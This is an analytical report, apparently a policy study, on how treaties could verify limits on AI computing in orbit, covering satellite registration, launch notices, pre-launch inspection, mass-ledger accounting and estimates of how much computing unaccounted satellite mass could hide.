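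When a state files promptly, a fair guess is that its registration data will be published about nine months after launch. The United States sent its data on the May and June 2025 launches on September 29, three to five months after launch. The UN's published version is dated December 23, but two months later UNOOSA still listed the submission among 24 in processing. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2020) shows that an earlier American note, dated January 31, 2019, was not published until October 2020. Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually registered a satellite within one or two years of launch, but took ten years or more for about 140 satellites.

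Secret satellites can take longer to report. The filing for May and June 2025 also lists three military satellites, USA 546, 547 and 548, that the United States had launched in November 2022. They had been close to geostationary orbit for almost three years before the United States told the UN about them. Jakhu and colleagues also describe a standard American practice of registering secret satellites under the temporary orbit they occupied during launch, so the registration doesn't show where they ended up.

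Few of the missing entries look deliberate. Jakhu and colleagues sorted 326 unregistered satellites by probable reason and classed only 17 as deliberate omissions. A later version of the table, *Unregistered Satellites*, lists 20. Most of the others were left out by oversight, belonged to states that did not take part, or had ties to several states, which made it unclear who should register them. Protostar 1, for example, launched on a French rocket in 2008, belonged to the American subsidiary of a Bermuda company, and none of the three governments registered it. An orbital data center with investors, chips and customers in several countries could easily cause the same confusion.

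American officials have also left satellites unregistered because they could not tell them apart. In December 2018, one Electron rocket released 11 American satellites. Trackers followed all 11 but could not tell which satellite each of five objects was, so the United States did not register those five.

The register is therefore too slow and too vague for a running count of mass. Observers would have to start from tracking catalogs, which also have gaps. Tesseract Academy's *An open ontology for space object catalogues* (2026) found that 58 percent of the objects listed as in orbit in one widely used public catalog had no published radar size. Another 180 objects had no known owner. The American catalog also withholds the orbits of some military satellites, though McDowell says the satellites are usually not hard to identify.

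States could start declaring mass without amending the treaty, since Article IV lets them add information whenever they like. UNOOSA already offers a model form with a section for the extra details the General Assembly has recommended. Governments could also pressure companies. *The need to improve registration practices* proposes that states let a company sell satellite services in their markets only if the responsible government has registered the company's satellites.

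### Notices before launch

Registration happens after launch, but several agreements also require notice beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a rocket for an attack. The widest is the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a political commitment from 2002 with more than 140 members. Before each launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket, a member is supposed to tell the others the general class of rocket, the launch area, the planned time window and the direction of flight. Members also report each year how many rockets they launched, but neither the advance notice nor the annual report covers the payload.

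The notices are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how many launches they cover. Compliance has been uneven. Russia stopped sending notices for a time in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. China, which made about 90 of the 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, has never joined the Code and so has no duty under it to announce its launches.

Bilateral agreements fill only some of this gap. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile test, and Russia has said it still follows that agreement. It does not cover ordinary satellite launches. The United States and Russia signed a memorandum in 2000 that would have included them, but it depended on a joint warning center in Moscow that never opened. Russia and China agreed in 2009 to notify each other of both missile and space launches,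 and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. The United States and China have no publicly known standing agreement that is comparable, although China did warn Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

These notices would help to confirm that nobody had missed a launch, but they do nothing to narrow the estimate of mass.

### What national licensing adds

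Governments learn much more about payloads through their own licensing, and the American system is the best documented. A company launching from the United States needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as does an American company launching from abroad. For the FAA's payload review, the applicant must give the payload's dimensions, weight and composition, its owner and operator, any hazardous materials, its intended orbit and what it will do there.

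The FAA shares the application with other agencies, including the Defense and State Departments. It can refuse a payload that would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. If the United States joined an agreement limiting computers in orbit, the FAA might be able to enforce it on that last ground without a new law. The review does not currently require applicants to state how many chips a payload carries. The FAA also does not review payloads that belong to the US government, the ones a rival would most want to know about.

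An applicant for an FCC satellite license must describe its radio frequencies, transmitters and orbits, and explain how it will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites. These filings are mostly public and often state a satellite's mass, but they need not show how much computing it does. The FCC does not license laser links, which orbital data centers would use for most of their traffic. The satellites still need a license because practically all of them use radio to receive commands.

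No American agency has the job of reviewing the computing itself. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers* says that US licensing covers launch, radio spectrum and imaging of the Earth, but has no specific rules for AI data centers. It also warns that companies could register satellites in countries with lenient rules, as shipowners do with ships.

Export controls do not close this gap, because American law does not treat a launch into space as an export. A company that would need a license to ship an advanced AI chip to China needs no export license to launch the same chip into an orbit that crosses China several times a day. Sending a satellite to a foreign launch site does count as an export, so the export licensing office could have a record of chips launched from India but none of chips launched from Florida. Transferring control of an orbiting satellite to an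 owner in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, also counts as an export.

China's published rules are broadly similar to the American ones. Regulations from 2002 require launch applicants to get a government permit and to apply for it nine months ahead. Military launches are exempt, just as American government payloads are exempt from the FAA's review. Under rules from 2001, a satellite's owner must enter it in the national registry within 60 days of its reaching orbit. Outsiders see little of this information. Jakhu and colleagues note that China set up the registry in 2001 but did not notify the UN until 2005, and that 31 of its recent small satellites were unregistered at the time of writing.

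### Satellites that the declarations missed

In April 2017 the American startup Swarm Technologies asked the FCC for permission to operate four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter the size of a standard CubeSat, which is a cube 10 cm on a side. The FCC refused that December, according to ARRL's *FCC reaches $900,000 settlement in unauthorized satellite launch case* (2019). Behind the Black's *FCC accuses satellite startup of launching satellites without a license* explains that the agency thought satellites so small would pose an unacceptable risk of collision. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorization from any government.

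The launch was not secret, and India had listed the SpaceBEEs among the rocket's payloads. But nobody at the launch site required Swarm to prove it had a license, and the FAA had no authority over an Indian rocket. The FCC found out within about two months and withdrew its approval of Swarm's next flight. In its December 2018 order, the FCC (2018) recorded that Swarm had admitted the violation. The company paid $900,000 and agreed to notify the agency before future launches. Via Satellite (2019) reported that FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly said the penalty was probably too small to deter others.

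Russia's Kosmos-2499 was a government satellite that trackers mistook for debris. On May 23, 2014, Russia launched what it described as three military satellites. The Space Review's *Dancing in the dark redux* recounts that within hours American trackers had cataloged the three satellites, the rocket's upper stage and a small fifth object. Two days later a hobbyist, Rui Barbosa, reported hearing that the rocket had carried a fourth satellite. By mid-June other hobbyists had seen the fifth object repeatedly change its orbit, which debris cannot do. But at the end of September the American catalog labeled the object as debris, and it did not list it as Kosmos-2499 until October 22, five months after launch.

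The hobbyists had reason to be suspicious, because in December 2013 Russia had also announced three satellites after launching four, and the American catalog had labeled the fourth, Kosmos-2491, as debris. The first public clue came more than four months later, when a user of a Russian space forum noticed that the official numbering had skipped ahead. By then Russia had listed all four satellites in a note to the UN of May 5, 2014, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Cosmos 2499*. Russia registered Kosmos-2499 that August, so both declarations, though late, were correct before the American catalog was.

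Mass estimates would not have exposed either satellite. Interfax (2014) quoted an industry source who put the total mass of the satellites on the May flight at about 950 kg. The extra satellite probably weighed around 50 kg, which is less than the likely error in any estimate of the rocket's load.

The United States has deliberately labeled satellites as debris. Jakhu and colleagues describe five secret American satellites that maneuver in orbit but are listed in the catalog as debris. The United States registered four of them with the UN, also as debris, and did not register the fifth.

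The third case is the X-37B, a small uncrewed American spaceplane. Before its fifth flight, in September 2017, the Air Force said the plane would deploy small satellites, but it never announced their release. When the plane landed on October 27, 2019, after 780 days, the official statement said the mission had carried small satellites. McDowell (2020), in *Was the X-37B/OTV mission 5 illegal under international law?*, pointed out in January that the satellites were in neither the American catalog nor the UN register, and called this an apparently unprecedented violation of the Convention.

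The following month, three new entries appeared in the catalog, USA 295, 296 and 297. They gave no orbits and listed all three satellites as having already left orbit, according to SatTrackCam (2020). The United States registered the satellites later that year. Secure World Foundation's *X-37B Orbital Test Vehicle* (2024) says that their release date is still unknown and that it is unclear whether they came from the plane or from the rocket that launched it. No outside observer had reported seeing them in orbit, and they became known because the Air Force mentioned them.

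When the X-37B lands, observers should subtract only its landing mass from their count of mass in orbit. If they assumed that it brought back everything it took up, they would also subtract the satellites it had left behind.

All these satellites were too small to hold much computing hardware. Hiding a large satellite would be harder. A state that wanted to put many chips in orbit could more easily declare the satellite on time, with the correct orbit, and describe it as a communications satellite.

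### Inspecting satellites before launch

Once a satellite is in orbit, a false description is hard to disprove. RUSI's *Checkmate?* notes that outsiders often cannot tell what a satellite is able to do unless a visible feature, such as a sensor, reveals it. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) points out that nobody can board a satellite to audit it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine it on the ground before launch.

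In March 1988, the Soviet Union submitted a plan to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to keep weapons out of space by inspecting objects before launch. An international inspectorate would have kept permanent teams at every launch site. The United States opposed negotiating a treaty on space weapons at the conference, and the plan was never adopted. Russia later lost interest in the idea. The draft treaty on space weapons that it introduced with China in 2008 contains no inspections and leaves verification to a possible later agreement.

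Inspection of missiles went much further. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Both came from a factory at Votkinsk, and their first stages looked alike from outside. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gate around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Americans measured every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, and they could have a missile's canister opened to look inside up to eight times a year.

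From 1990 the American inspectors also had an X-ray machine, CargoScan, that could image a missile inside its canister. They X-rayed only part of each missile, to measure the width of the second stage, which differed between the two types. That March the factory shipped several missiles without letting the inspectors X-ray them, and the two governments had to settle a dispute over how the machine would work. Monitoring continued until 2001 under this treaty and until 2009 under START, which limited throw-weight.

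The same tools would work at a spaceport. Inspectors could weigh each payload on the scales the launch company already uses. A scale accurate to 0.1 percent would measure a 17.5-tonne payload to within about 18 kg, whereas an observer who assumed a Falcon 9 was fully loaded could be wrong by several tonnes.

X-rays could then show what was inside. The fraction that passes straight through an object is

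T = e^(−μρx),

where μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays, ρ is the object's average density and x its thickness. For the high-energy X-rays in cargo scanners, μ is about 0.035 square centimeters per gram in most materials. A satellite 3 meters thick with an average density of 0.2 grams per cubic centimeter would let through

e^(−0.035 × 0.2 × 300) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percent, which is plenty for a clear image. Full propellant tanks would cast shadows, so inspectors would need views from several angles. The dose should not worry the owner, since a scan delivers less than a thousandth of the radiation that a satellite's electronics typically absorb in a year in low orbit.

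After the scan, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody changed the payload before liftoff. They could put tamper-evident seals on it, watch the crew close the fairing, and keep a camera on the rocket until it flew. Without such safeguards, a technician could replace a dummy box with a rack of chips the night before launch.

Staffing would be a bigger problem than technology. The American inspectors at Votkinsk watched one gate, but orbital rockets launch from dozens of sites, and 2025 averaged almost one launch attempt a day. For mass-produced satellites, it would be easier to inspect at the factory and seal each shipment.

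Inspectors could also take random samples. If one satellite in 50 contains hidden computers and inspectors fully examine 150 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every one is

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percent. If only one in 1,000 contains them, the same confidence requires about 3,000 inspections. But the cheater would then have only 11 satellites with hidden computers in a constellation the size of Starlink.

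### Military secrets

The strongest opposition to inspection before launch would come from armed forces and intelligence agencies. A spy satellite's dimensions can reveal the size of its telescope, and its propellant load shows how far it can maneuver. Since 1999, American law has required Defense Department monitors to accompany even much less sensitive American satellites to many foreign launch sites, to keep the hosts from learning about the satellites' technology.

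However, inspectors do not need to see everything. Under START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles without learning how the warheads worked, because covers hid their shapes. If a covered object was supposedly not a warhead, inspectors could hold a neutron detector next to it to confirm that it was not nuclear.

Negotiators could similarly pick a few facts about satellites for inspectors to check. Inspectors might weigh a closed container, for example, and learn only whether it was under an agreed limit. A machine could scan the satellite and show a green light if it found fewer than an agreed number of AI chips, without displaying the image. American, Russian and UN experts developed devices like this for nuclear material in the 1990s. But both sides have to trust the machine. The host worries that it secretly records the image, and the inspectors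 worry that the host has rigged it to show green.

States could also exempt a fixed number of secret satellites and accept the uncertainty. If a country launched ten a year and inspectors confirmed only that none weighed more than 10 tonnes, the mass that might contain hidden computers would grow by up to 100 tonnes a year. Whether rivals could accept this depends on how much computing power can be built into 100 tonnes of satellites.

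### Telling a computing satellite from a communications satellite

An inspector with full access should be able to recognize a satellite built mainly for computing. SpaceX's AI1 design has 150 kilowatts of power, several times as much as very large communications satellites, so the size of its solar panels alone would be enough to identify it.

At lower power, the inspector could trace where the electricity goes. A communications satellite uses much of its electricity to run amplifiers connected to antennas, and some of that energy leaves as radio waves. Nearly all the electricity in a computing satellite goes to processors and turns into heat. If a 20-kilowatt communications satellite transmits 4 kilowatts by radio, it has to shed 16 kilowatts of heat, while a computing satellite of the same power needs radiators for almost all 20. If cables as thick as those that normally feed the amplifiers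 led instead to a box of circuit boards with its own cooling system, that would be a strong sign of a data center.

Satellites that do both jobs are harder to classify. Modern communications satellites already contain powerful processors to route data and steer their radio beams. An owner could add a few AI chips to each one, and the satellite would still work as described. If an AI1 carries one 72-chip Kyber Galaxy system, it has about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a communications satellite with 10 kilowatts to spare could run about five chips, and a constellation of 10,000 such satellites could run about 50,000 chips.

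An agreement would therefore work better if it limited the number of AI chips, or the power available to them, rather than trying to sort satellites into types. Inspectors could count the chips. The largest AI processors are surrounded by stacks of memory in packages several centimeters across, and an X-ray machine made for circuit boards shows that layout clearly. A cargo scanner produces a coarser image, so inspectors would have to ask the owner to remove suspicious boxes for a closer look. For mass-produced satellites, they could take one apart completely and check that the others match its weight and X-ray image.

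Custom chips would be the hardest to judge. A company could design a processor that steers radio beams but can also run AI models, and its package would look the same in either role. Inspectors would need the design files to rule this out, and few companies would give those to a rival government. Without the files, inspectors could treat every large processor as a possible AI chip and count it at its maximum power draw, but this would overstate the computing on satellites used only for communications.

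## From missing mass to hidden computing power

Lift capacities, declarations and inspections apply to one launch at a time. To find out how much hidden hardware could be in orbit, observers have to combine them across launches in a mass ledger, a running account of what has gone up, what has come down and what is still there. They can then convert any unexplained mass into an upper limit on hidden computing power.

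### The ledger equation

Over any period, the mass in orbit changes according to

S₁ = S₀ + L − R,

where S₀ is the mass in orbit at the start, L the mass launched, R the mass that burned up, landed or left for deep space, and S₁ the mass that should be there at the end. Subtracting the mass I that observers can identify gives the unaccounted mass, which is the earlier limit on hidden mass with the opening stock added:

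U = S₀ + L − R − I.

Suppose 14,000 tonnes of satellites are in orbit on January 1. During the year, rockets launch another 3,000 tonnes, while 1,200 tonnes burn up, 100 tonnes land and 20 tonnes leave for deep space. That should leave 15,680 tonnes in orbit on December 31. If trackers can identify only 15,500 tonnes, 180 tonnes are unaccounted for.

Re-entries are the largest part of R. As *Space waste* (2025) points out, re-entry is the only workable way to clear dead satellites out of low orbit, so this part will grow as launches increase. SpaceX had launched 10,801 Starlink satellites by late December 2025, and 1,391 of them had re-entered, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). If the company replaces its present fleet every five years, more than 2,200 satellites weighing about 1,250 tonnes will burn up each year. Nobody can weigh a satellite as it burns, so observers have to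 use its launch mass. They should subtract it only after seeing the satellite's orbit decay, because a satellite that trackers have lost may still be in orbit.

Landings can go unrecorded. In June 2026, Starfall Demo, a 2.1-tonne SpaceX capsule launched on a Falcon 9, circled the Earth twice and came down in the Pacific. According to Jonathan's Space Report (2026), the US Space Force never cataloged it. An observer who relied on the official catalog would find a launch with no matching payload. This error is safe because it makes the upper limit on hidden computing too high.

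Departures are the hardest to check. In the 2020 talk *The General Catalog of Space Objects (GCAT)*, McDowell said that no one is responsible for tracking objects more than 150,000 km away. Some departed objects come back. In 2002 astronomers found an apparent asteroid orbiting the Earth that was actually a rocket stage from the 1969 Apollo 12 mission. It left again after about a year. A state could park hardware far from Earth and bring it back later, so observers should keep a separate list of departures.

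Satellites also lose mass by burning propellant. The simplest way to account for this is to use launch mass throughout, so that burned propellant counts as both launched and identified. But an owner could then claim that a satellite carried three tonnes of propellant when it carried one tonne of propellant and two of computers.

### What nuclear inspectors learned about missing material

Nuclear plants have used the same calculation for decades. Staff add what arrived during a period to the plutonium or uranium on hand at the start, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check these accounts, calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, even when the operator is honest, because every measurement has error and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and tanks.

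Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference should worry them. Let σ be the standard error of the whole sum. If they raise an alarm whenever the difference exceeds 1.645σ, an honest plant will set off a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A thief who takes a mass M shifts the expected difference up by M. For the alarm to go off 95 percent of the time, the theft must be at least

M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ.

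Anyone who steals less has a fair chance of escaping notice.

If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kg, its accounting can reliably detect only thefts of about 260 kg or more. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a first bomb. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kg of plutonium short, about 3 percent of everything it had separated in 25 years. After a review they attributed most of the shortfall to plutonium left in waste and to radioactive decay, but 59 kg remained unexplained. No one has shown that any was stolen. Because accounting alone is this weak at large plants, inspectors also use seals and cameras.

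Accounts for space are also weaker because nobody weighs the satellites in orbit, whereas staff at a nuclear plant measure what is left at the end of the period. If observers rely on the owner's figure for a satellite's mass, they add it at launch and subtract it when they identify the satellite. Any error cancels, so U is zero whatever the satellite weighs. Such a ledger can reveal a missing satellite but not an overweight one. To detect extra mass, observers need an independent figure for what was launched, such as the rocket's lift capacity or a reading from a scale at the launch site.

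### How errors add up

Errors in the masses of individual satellites may be random or systematic. Random errors are as likely to be high as low, so they partly cancel. A systematic error is the same for every satellite, so it doesn't cancel at all. For N satellites, each with a random error s and a shared error b, the error in the total is

σ = √(N s² + N² b²).

The size of these errors in public data is uncertain. In GCAT, McDowell puts a question mark beside masses he has had to estimate, and describes these as "hopefully good to about 20 percent". Suppose 4,500 satellites averaging 700 kg are launched in a year, and each listed mass is off by 20 percent, or 140 kg. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by only about 9 tonnes (140 kg times the square root of 4,500). If they are all in the same direction, the total is off by 630 tonnes. By the rule for nuclear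 plants, the smallest hidden mass that observers could reliably detect would be about 31 tonnes in the first case and 2,100 in the second.

Estimates of satellite mass are prone to shared errors because companies now build satellites by the thousand to one design. When SpaceX began launching its V2 Mini satellites in 2023, it did not publish their mass, and the trade publication SpaceNews inferred about 800 kg from regulatory filings. One filing lists a larger model, the V2, at 2,000 kg, but McDowell notes that this figure was deliberately too high, to be cautious in a re-entry calculation. He tentatively estimates 1,250 kg. If he is right, an analyst who used the filing would overstate the mass of every V2 by 60 percent. Inspectors could remove most of such an error by weighing a few satellites of each model.

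### How far the public totals disagree

Two public sources add up the mass launched each year, and their totals for 2025 differ by 482 tonnes. Jonathan's Space Pages gives 3,194 tonnes, while BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives 2,712, or 15 percent less.

| | McDowell | BryceTech |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launch attempts, 2025 | 329 | 325 |
| Payloads launched, 2025 | 4,526 | 4,544 |
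| Total mass, 2025 (tonnes) | 3,194 | 2,712 |
| Average mass per payload, 2025 (kg) | 706 | 597 |
| Average mass per payload, 2026 so far (kg) | 654 | 583 |

The sources nearly agree on the number of launches and payloads, so the difference must come mainly from the masses they assign. Starlink is the most likely source. BryceTech counts 3,511 internet satellites launched into low orbits in 2025, most of them Starlinks, and an extra 137 kg on each would account for the whole 482 tonnes. SpaceX switched to a lighter model around then, and by BryceTech's figures the average mass of a small satellite fell from 632 kg in 2024 to 518 kg in 2025. McDowell may have assigned a higher mass to some of the new satellites.

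Test flights explain some of the rest. McDowell's 329 attempts include three Starship flights that stopped just short of orbit. SpaceNews left those out and counted 324, according to AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026), and BryceTech's count of 325 suggests that it did the same. McDowell's *Ship 35 (Launch 271, 2025-U02)* lists eight dummy Starlinks on one of the three flights, in May 2025, as separate objects. If all three flights carried eight dummies of two tonnes each, they would add 48 tonnes, a tenth of the difference. If McDowell also counts the ships as payload, as he does the Space Shuttle, three ships of more than 100 tonnes each would explain most of the difference, but his page doesn't mention them.

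Failed launches can't explain the difference, because BryceTech includes satellites that never reached orbit, which raises its total. The difference also persists in 2026, when McDowell's average payload is about 12 percent heavier than BryceTech's, though his figure runs to about September and BryceTech's only to June. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the two sources estimate mass.

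Each source also revises its own figures. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2025) put the total for the third quarter of 2025 at 616 tonnes. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) gave 640 tonnes for the same quarter, 4 percent more, even though it listed four fewer spacecraft. Aviation Week's article on McDowell's year-end analysis put American payloads at 2,921 tons for 2025. McDowell's website now gives 2,712 tonnes, which by coincidence is also BryceTech's total for the whole world. Even if Aviation Week meant short tons, its figure and McDowell's differ by 2 percent.

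By about late September 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages had recorded 2,121 tonnes launched that year, of which 1,811 were American and 215 Chinese. At that pace, the year would end at just under 2,900 tonnes, less than in 2025 but more than the 2,539 tonnes that an older copy of the page gives for 2024. BryceTech counted 1,380 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 6 percent more than in the first half of 2025. The two sources therefore conflict on whether launched mass is still growing. Regular Starship flights would probably add enough mass to settle the question.

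McDowell also estimates the mass now in orbit. On November 26, 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 18,154 tonnes, made up of 13,918 tonnes of payloads, 4,074 tonnes of rocket stages and 162 tonnes of detached parts. It listed 11,132 pieces of debris but gave no mass for them. Observers can't check the total in orbit by subtracting it from the 45,790 tonnes of payload launched since 1957, because the launch total counts the Shuttle again on each of its flights. The Shuttle weighed about 100 tonnes in orbit, so this alone adds roughly 13,000 tonnes.

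### How many kilograms make a kilowatt

Mass per kilowatt is the number of kilograms of spacecraft needed to deliver one kilowatt of electricity to the computers. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, adds it up from four parts:

m = m(solar panels) + m(batteries) + m(radiators) + m(everything else).

His main example is a satellite that delivers one megawatt to its chips. It flies in a dawn–dusk orbit, above the line between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. It needs about 5,600 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators. Together with batteries, the panels and radiators weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt. Structure, thrusters, antennas, shielding and packaging for the chips bring the total to between 34 and 59 kg per kilowatt.

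The orbit affects the answer because a satellite has to store energy for any time it spends in the Earth's shadow. In an ordinary low orbit it is dark for about 35 minutes of each 95-minute circuit. With middling values from Turyshev's tables, a battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, uses 40 percent of its charge each time and keeps 80 percent of its capacity as it ages would weigh

(1,000 × 35/60) / (200 × 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 9 kg

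for each kilowatt. The panels must also be larger, since they have to power the computers and recharge the batteries in the remaining hour. Someone hiding a data center would therefore have good reason to choose a dawn–dusk orbit, and observers should look hardest at unexplained satellites there.

Radiators can be lighter if they run hotter, because the heat they give off rises with the fourth power of temperature. In Turyshev's model, a square meter at 350 kelvins (77 °C) radiates about 650 watts, less whatever it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Raising the temperature to 400 kelvins would cut the radiators' mass by about 40 percent. But the chips must be hotter than the radiators for heat to flow between them, and processors work badly or fail when they get too hot.

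Forethought's figures imply a similar ratio. In its slow scenario, 1,095 Starship launches put about 4 gigawatts of computing in orbit. At Forethought's 150 tonnes per launch, that is 41 kg per kilowatt.

Elon Musk's target is much lower, at 10 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel quotes him as proposing to launch a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton supplying 100 kilowatts of computing. This would be difficult even with the best technology in the studies. The lightest solar panels in Turyshev's range produce 165 watts per kilogram, so they would weigh 6.1 kg per kilowatt. The lightest radiators Forethought considers, which no one has yet flown at this scale, would add 2.8 kg. That leaves about 1 kg per kilowatt for the computers and the rest of the satellite.

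Existing satellites fall in between. Van Berkel estimates from the size of the solar panels that an 800-kg V2 Mini can generate 40 kilowatts in sunlight, or 20 kg per kilowatt. That is the panels' raw output, before losses and time in shadow, so the mass per kilowatt delivered to computers would be higher.

An observer who wants a safe limit should choose the lowest plausible ratio of mass to power, since a lighter design fits more computing into the same missing mass. For now, 10 kg per kilowatt is a cautious choice. If all 150 kilowatts of an AI1's power went to its chips, the satellite would weigh 5 to 9 tonnes by Turyshev's figures and 1.5 tonnes by Musk's. Weighing the first Starmind satellites would narrow the range of plausible ratios considerably.

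### Turning missing tonnes into megawatts

To convert unaccounted mass into computing power, divide it by mass per kilowatt. The table does this for four amounts.

| Unaccounted mass | At 59 kg/kW | At 34 kg/kW | At 10 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 tonnes: 5 percent of 2025 launches | 2.7 MW | 4.7 MW | 16 MW |
| 482 tonnes: the gap between the two public totals | 8 MW | 14 MW | 48 MW |
| 827 tonnes: unused capacity on 2025 Falcon 9 flights | 14 MW | 24 MW | 83 MW |
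| 10,000 tonnes: 1 percent of a million tonnes | 170 MW | 290 MW | 1,000 MW |

The first row assumes that observers can account for all but 5 percent of the mass launched in 2025. The two public totals differ by about three times that much, so reaching 5 percent would require declared masses and some weighing. The unexplained 160 tonnes could support between 3 and 16 megawatts of computing.

In the third row, observers trust no declarations and count every rocket as full. SpaceX flew 165 Falcon 9 missions in 2025. If each could have lifted 18.5 tonnes while saving enough propellant to land, the total capacity was about 3,050 tonnes. BryceTech estimates that SpaceX launched 2,225 tonnes of spacecraft that year, so about 827 tonnes of capacity was unused or unexplained. This is five times the mass in the first row, and it covers only one type of rocket.

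A hidden fleet of 3 to 16 megawatts would have 0.3 to 1.6 percent of the power of one of the largest AI data centers of 2026. Companies planned to open several of these during the year, each of about one gigawatt, including OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. By van Berkel's figure of 120 kilowatts per rack, the fleet would be equivalent to 23 to 133 racks, compared with about 8,000 in a one-gigawatt data center.

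Some proposed agreements, however, set limits far below the scale of a large data center. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty. The treaty would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two standard servers hold 16 H100s and draw about 20 kilowatts. In orbit, such a cluster would weigh 0.2 to 1.2 tonnes and fit on one small satellite. The 160 tonnes in the first row could hide about 135 to 800 such clusters.

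Better scales would not close this gap. If inspectors had weighed every payload launched in 2025 on scales that could all be off by 0.1 percent in the same direction, the total would be uncertain by 3.2 tonnes. That is still enough mass for 54 kilowatts of computing by the least favorable figure or 320 kilowatts by Musk's, which is about 3 to 16 clusters at the draft's threshold.

MIRI's draft would also ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Van Berkel puts the speed of a modern rack at about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second and says that training uses 40 to 70 percent of that speed. Even the smallest hidden fleet in the table, with 23 racks' worth of chips, could then pass the limit in under three days if its satellites exchanged data as quickly as racks on the ground. Real laser links would slow the training, perhaps by a lot, but a hidden fleet could run for years.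 Mass accounting can therefore rule out a secret fleet the size of a leading data center, but it can't enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

Unaccounted-for mass also builds up. If 160 tonnes go missing every year and satellites last five years, up to 800 tonnes of hidden hardware could be working at once, enough for 14 to 80 megawatts.

The last row uses the launch rate Musk wants. A million tonnes a year is more than 300 times the mass launched in 2025 and would take about 18 full Starship flights a day. An error of 1 percent would equal the cargo of 67 flights each year, enough to hide a data center as large as any in 2026. To limit hidden mass to 160 tonnes, observers would need to account for all but 0.016 percent of the total, which is beyond the accuracy of the scales in the example above.

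Whether one percent is acceptable would depend on the agreement. A hidden gigawatt might not matter much if rivals openly ran 100 gigawatts in orbit and mainly wanted to keep a rough balance, but it would be a serious violation of a treaty that banned large training runs.

### Computers inside declared satellites

The most serious objection to the ledger is that an evader can hide computing power without any mass going missing. If the owner of a communications constellation hid AI processors in its satellites but declared their correct total mass, the ledger would show no discrepancy.

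The owner could have an innocent reason for carrying the processors. Turyshev considers computing aboard communications satellites one of the more credible early uses of orbital computing, because the processors share a structure, pointing system and radio links that the satellite needs anyway. Sharing these also means the processors add less mass per kilowatt than a separate computing satellite would.

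Observers can still use the ledger to set an upper limit by ignoring descriptions of the satellites and treating every one as a possible data center. The 13,918 tonnes of payloads in orbit in November 2026 could support at most 236 to 409 megawatts by Turyshev's figures, or 1.4 gigawatts by Musk's. That is about as much power as one or two of the largest data centers on the ground. The limit still relies on the catalog's masses. At Musk's launch rate, it would soon stop being useful, because rockets would lift another 13,918 tonnes in about five days.

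Power and cooling set tighter limits than mass does, because every kilowatt of computing needs a surface to collect sunlight and another to shed heat. By mass alone, at 10 kg per kilowatt, each of 10,000 satellites like the V2 Mini could run 80 kilowatts of computers, or 800 megawatts for the fleet. But each has only about 100 square meters of solar panels, which generate perhaps 40 kilowatts in sunlight and average about 25 over a full orbit. That lowers the fleet's limit to 250 megawatts.

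Cooling limits may lower the figure further. Van Berkel calculates that shedding 40 kilowatts at 370 kelvins takes 38 square meters of radiator surface, and he judges from pictures that the V2 Mini has a half to a third of that. If so, each satellite can shed only 13 to 20 kilowatts, or 130 to 200 megawatts for the fleet. This range is rough, because he also offers other explanations for the small radiators, such as less efficient panels or fins that add surface area.

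Most of that power goes to the satellites' real work. If the owner could divert a tenth of it, the hidden computing would draw 13 to 20 megawatts, as much as the most generous estimate for 160 tonnes of missing mass. A large constellation is therefore at least as good a hiding place as any error in the ledger, and the owner wouldn't have to conceal a launch. Like any hidden fleet in orbit, though, the constellation would be better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

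An owner who wanted more power than the satellites can spare would have to enlarge them. By Turyshev's figures, another 5 kilowatts takes about 28 square meters of panels and 12.5 square meters of radiators, which weigh nearly 150 kg with batteries. That is 18 percent of a V2 Mini's mass, which is within the error of an estimated mass in McDowell's catalog. The two public totals for 2025 differ by almost as much, the equivalent of 137 kg per satellite. There is no sign that hidden computers explain that difference, but mass figures this uncertain couldn't rule them out. Panels that are 28 percent larger are easier to notice than the extra mass, because observers can compare their size with the declared design.

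The use of spare power is harder to detect because it changes nothing on the outside of the satellite. A satellite in low orbit spends much of its time over oceans, where it has few customers, and it could run AI models there with the solar panels and radiators it already has. The only new parts would be the chips, which weigh little, and the hardware to connect and cool them.

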